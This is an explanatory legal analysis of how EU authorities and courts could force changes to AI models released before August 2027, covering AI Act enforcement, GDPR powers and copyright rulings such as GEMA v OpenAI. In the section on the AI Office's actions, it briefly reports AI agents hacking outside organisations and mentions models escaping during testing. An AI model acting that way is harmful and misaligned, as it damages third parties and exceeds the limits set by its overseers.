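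### Do these powers reach older models before August 2027?

EU authorities and courts almost certainly can't force a change to an older model over ordinary duties such as documentation before August 2027. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to older models, and PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement for them. Until then, the Commission has little basis for fining a provider that hasn't met these duties.

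The rules are less clear for older models that pose systemic risks. Article 111(3) gives providers more time to meet their obligations, but it doesn't mention the Commission's powers. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model for systemic risks without alleging any breach, and the results can lead to a mitigation request. Read literally, these articles would let the AI Office now test a dangerous model released in 2024 and ask the provider to make it safer.

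The Commission's answer that the Act "will apply" only from 2027 suggests otherwise, but it is informal and not very precise. It also gives 31 December 2030 as the date for high-risk systems used by public authorities, whereas the Act says August 2030. The implementing regulation gives a provider a better argument. Under it, the Commission needs at least preliminary evidence of an infringement before it can order emergency measures, including keeping a model off the market. It is hard to see what the provider of an older model could be infringing before its obligations fall due.

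The AI Office seems likely to contact some providers before the deadline, since it may have to ask for training details to tell whether a release counts as an older model.

### What the AI Office has done so far

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received one. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Most requests went to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office.

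On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

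As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known cases of the AI Office requiring a change to an older model, and no publicly known fines. The Commission hasn't published a list of the models it asked about, so some of its copyright questions may concern older ones. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short.

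A newspaper that suspects a model was trained on its opted-out articles has no formal right to make the AI Office act. Under Article 89, the right to complain about a model's provider belongs to companies that build products on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool open to everyone, but it covers certain AI systems rather than the models they are built on. The newspaper can still write to the AI Office, and it can sue.

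### Data protection authorities

The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a provider can't rely on paragraph 111 against a data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and has no grace period for older models. Under Article 58, national authorities can order a company to erase data or bring its processing into line with the law, and they can limit or ban the processing.

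Training data scraped from the web contains a lot of personal data, such as names, forum posts and biographies. It is harder to say whether the finished model also contains personal data. The Irish data protection authority, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The Board answered in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

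The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data from it, or obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to assess each model individually.

If a company trained its model unlawfully but the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later use, and the unlawful training doesn't make that use unlawful. If personal data remain in the model, the data protection authority has to examine whether the later use is also unlawful. A second company that deploys the model should have made reasonable checks on how the developer trained it. Unlearning could in theory make the model anonymous, but the provider would struggle to prove that the personal data were gone.

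The Board says an authority can fine the company, temporarily limit the processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if the facts justify the order and it is proportionate. The authority may take retraining into account when it decides whether deletion would be proportionate, so a provider that offers to retrain might avoid a deletion order. The opinion guides authorities in individual cases and doesn't require every provider to retrain.

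Authorities also have quicker tools. In January 2025, the Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of users in Italy, after it gave unsatisfactory answers about what it collected and why. The order didn't require DeepSeek to change its models, which anyone could still download.

Individuals can also ask a data protection authority to order changes to a model. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to stop producing such errors. An authority that granted such a request would force a change to an older model, though a very small one.

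The GDPR may become more lenient on this point. In November 2025, the Commission proposed special rules for sensitive data, such as information on health or religion, that a company finds in an AI model despite having tried to keep such data out. The company would have to remove the data, but if that took disproportionate effort, it could instead prevent the model from revealing them, for example by filtering its outputs. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council to become law. It is separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026.

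### GEMA v OpenAI

A copyright case has come closer to forcing a change to older models. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both released before August 2025.

GEMA presented evidence that short prompts asking for the lyrics had made the chatbot reproduce much of the text. The court compared these answers with the lyrics in the training data and found that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics.

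OpenAI argued that its models don't store individual texts, and that users are responsible for what they prompt a chatbot to write. The court rejected both arguments. It held that memorised lyrics are legally copies, even though they exist only as numerical parameters, because people can retrieve them with ordinary prompts. It also held that the EU exception for text and data mining covers copies made to prepare and analyse training data, but not lasting copies inside the finished model. That part of the ruling doesn't depend on opt-outs, so a provider that had respected every opt-out could still lose if its model reproduced a protected work.

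The court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing, give GEMA information about its use of the lyrics, and pay damages. The judgment was open to appeal.

OpenAI can use a filter to comply with the part of the ruling about the chatbot's answers, as long as the filter catches the nine songs. But the court also found an infringement inside the models, and a filter doesn't remove the lyrics from them. To end that infringement, OpenAI would have to buy a licence, stop using the models where the ruling applies, or change them, and the court let the company choose which.

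Getting a licence or retiring the models would usually be the simplest response, since providers replace their models often. If OpenAI wanted to keep the models without a licence, it could try unlearning, which is easier for nine songs than for a newspaper's whole archive. GEMA proved that the models contained copies by getting them to output the lyrics, and it would have trouble proving that the copies were still there if nobody could do that any longer. But later changes to the model might bring the lyrics back.

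### From nine lyrics to other models

The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) lists "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" among the disputed songs. Rath's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrecht gegen KI-Musikfirma* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

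The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the court again treated memorisation as copying. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses some detail but still contains the work. Applying American law, the court also found that Suno had infringed copyright by training in the United States. Suno had bypassed download restrictions to take the songs from YouTube. This part of the ruling could matter to other providers because many older models were trained outside the EU, although the court's jurisdiction rested partly on a German law about collecting societies.

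The case also shows that copyright liability depends little on the AI Act. Suno lost even though it may have none of the duties described earlier. The European Commission's guidelines give a model that can only generate music as an example of one that isn't general-purpose.

Both judgments bind only the parties and concern only the works in dispute. A publisher that wanted the same order against another provider would have to sue and show that the model had memorised its works. It couldn't show this for most works in a training set, because models memorise only some of their training data. Courts also disagree on whether a model's parameters can be an infringing copy. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the English High Court held that an image generator's parameters weren't an infringing copy, though English judgments don't bind courts in the EU.

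### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice could settle some of this for the whole EU in case C-250/25. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google after its chatbot summarised one of the publisher's articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether such a summary makes the publisher's work available to the public, whether training a language model involves copying, whether the exception for text and data mining covers that copying, and whether the provider is responsible for what the chatbot writes.

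The case was still pending in July 2026, when the European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that the Court would rule "in due course". The Commission was also preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive, so legislators might eventually change the exception.

The Court will interpret the law, and the Hungarian court will then decide the dispute, so the Court itself won't order Google or anyone else to retrain a model. But its interpretations normally apply to past conduct as well, so a model's age wouldn't automatically protect it. If the Court held that the exception doesn't cover training on protected works, rightholders across the EU could sue over models already on the market, and national judges would have to decide in each case whether money was enough or the model had to change. Even if it held that the exception covers training, providers couldn't rely on it for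 works with a valid opt-out.
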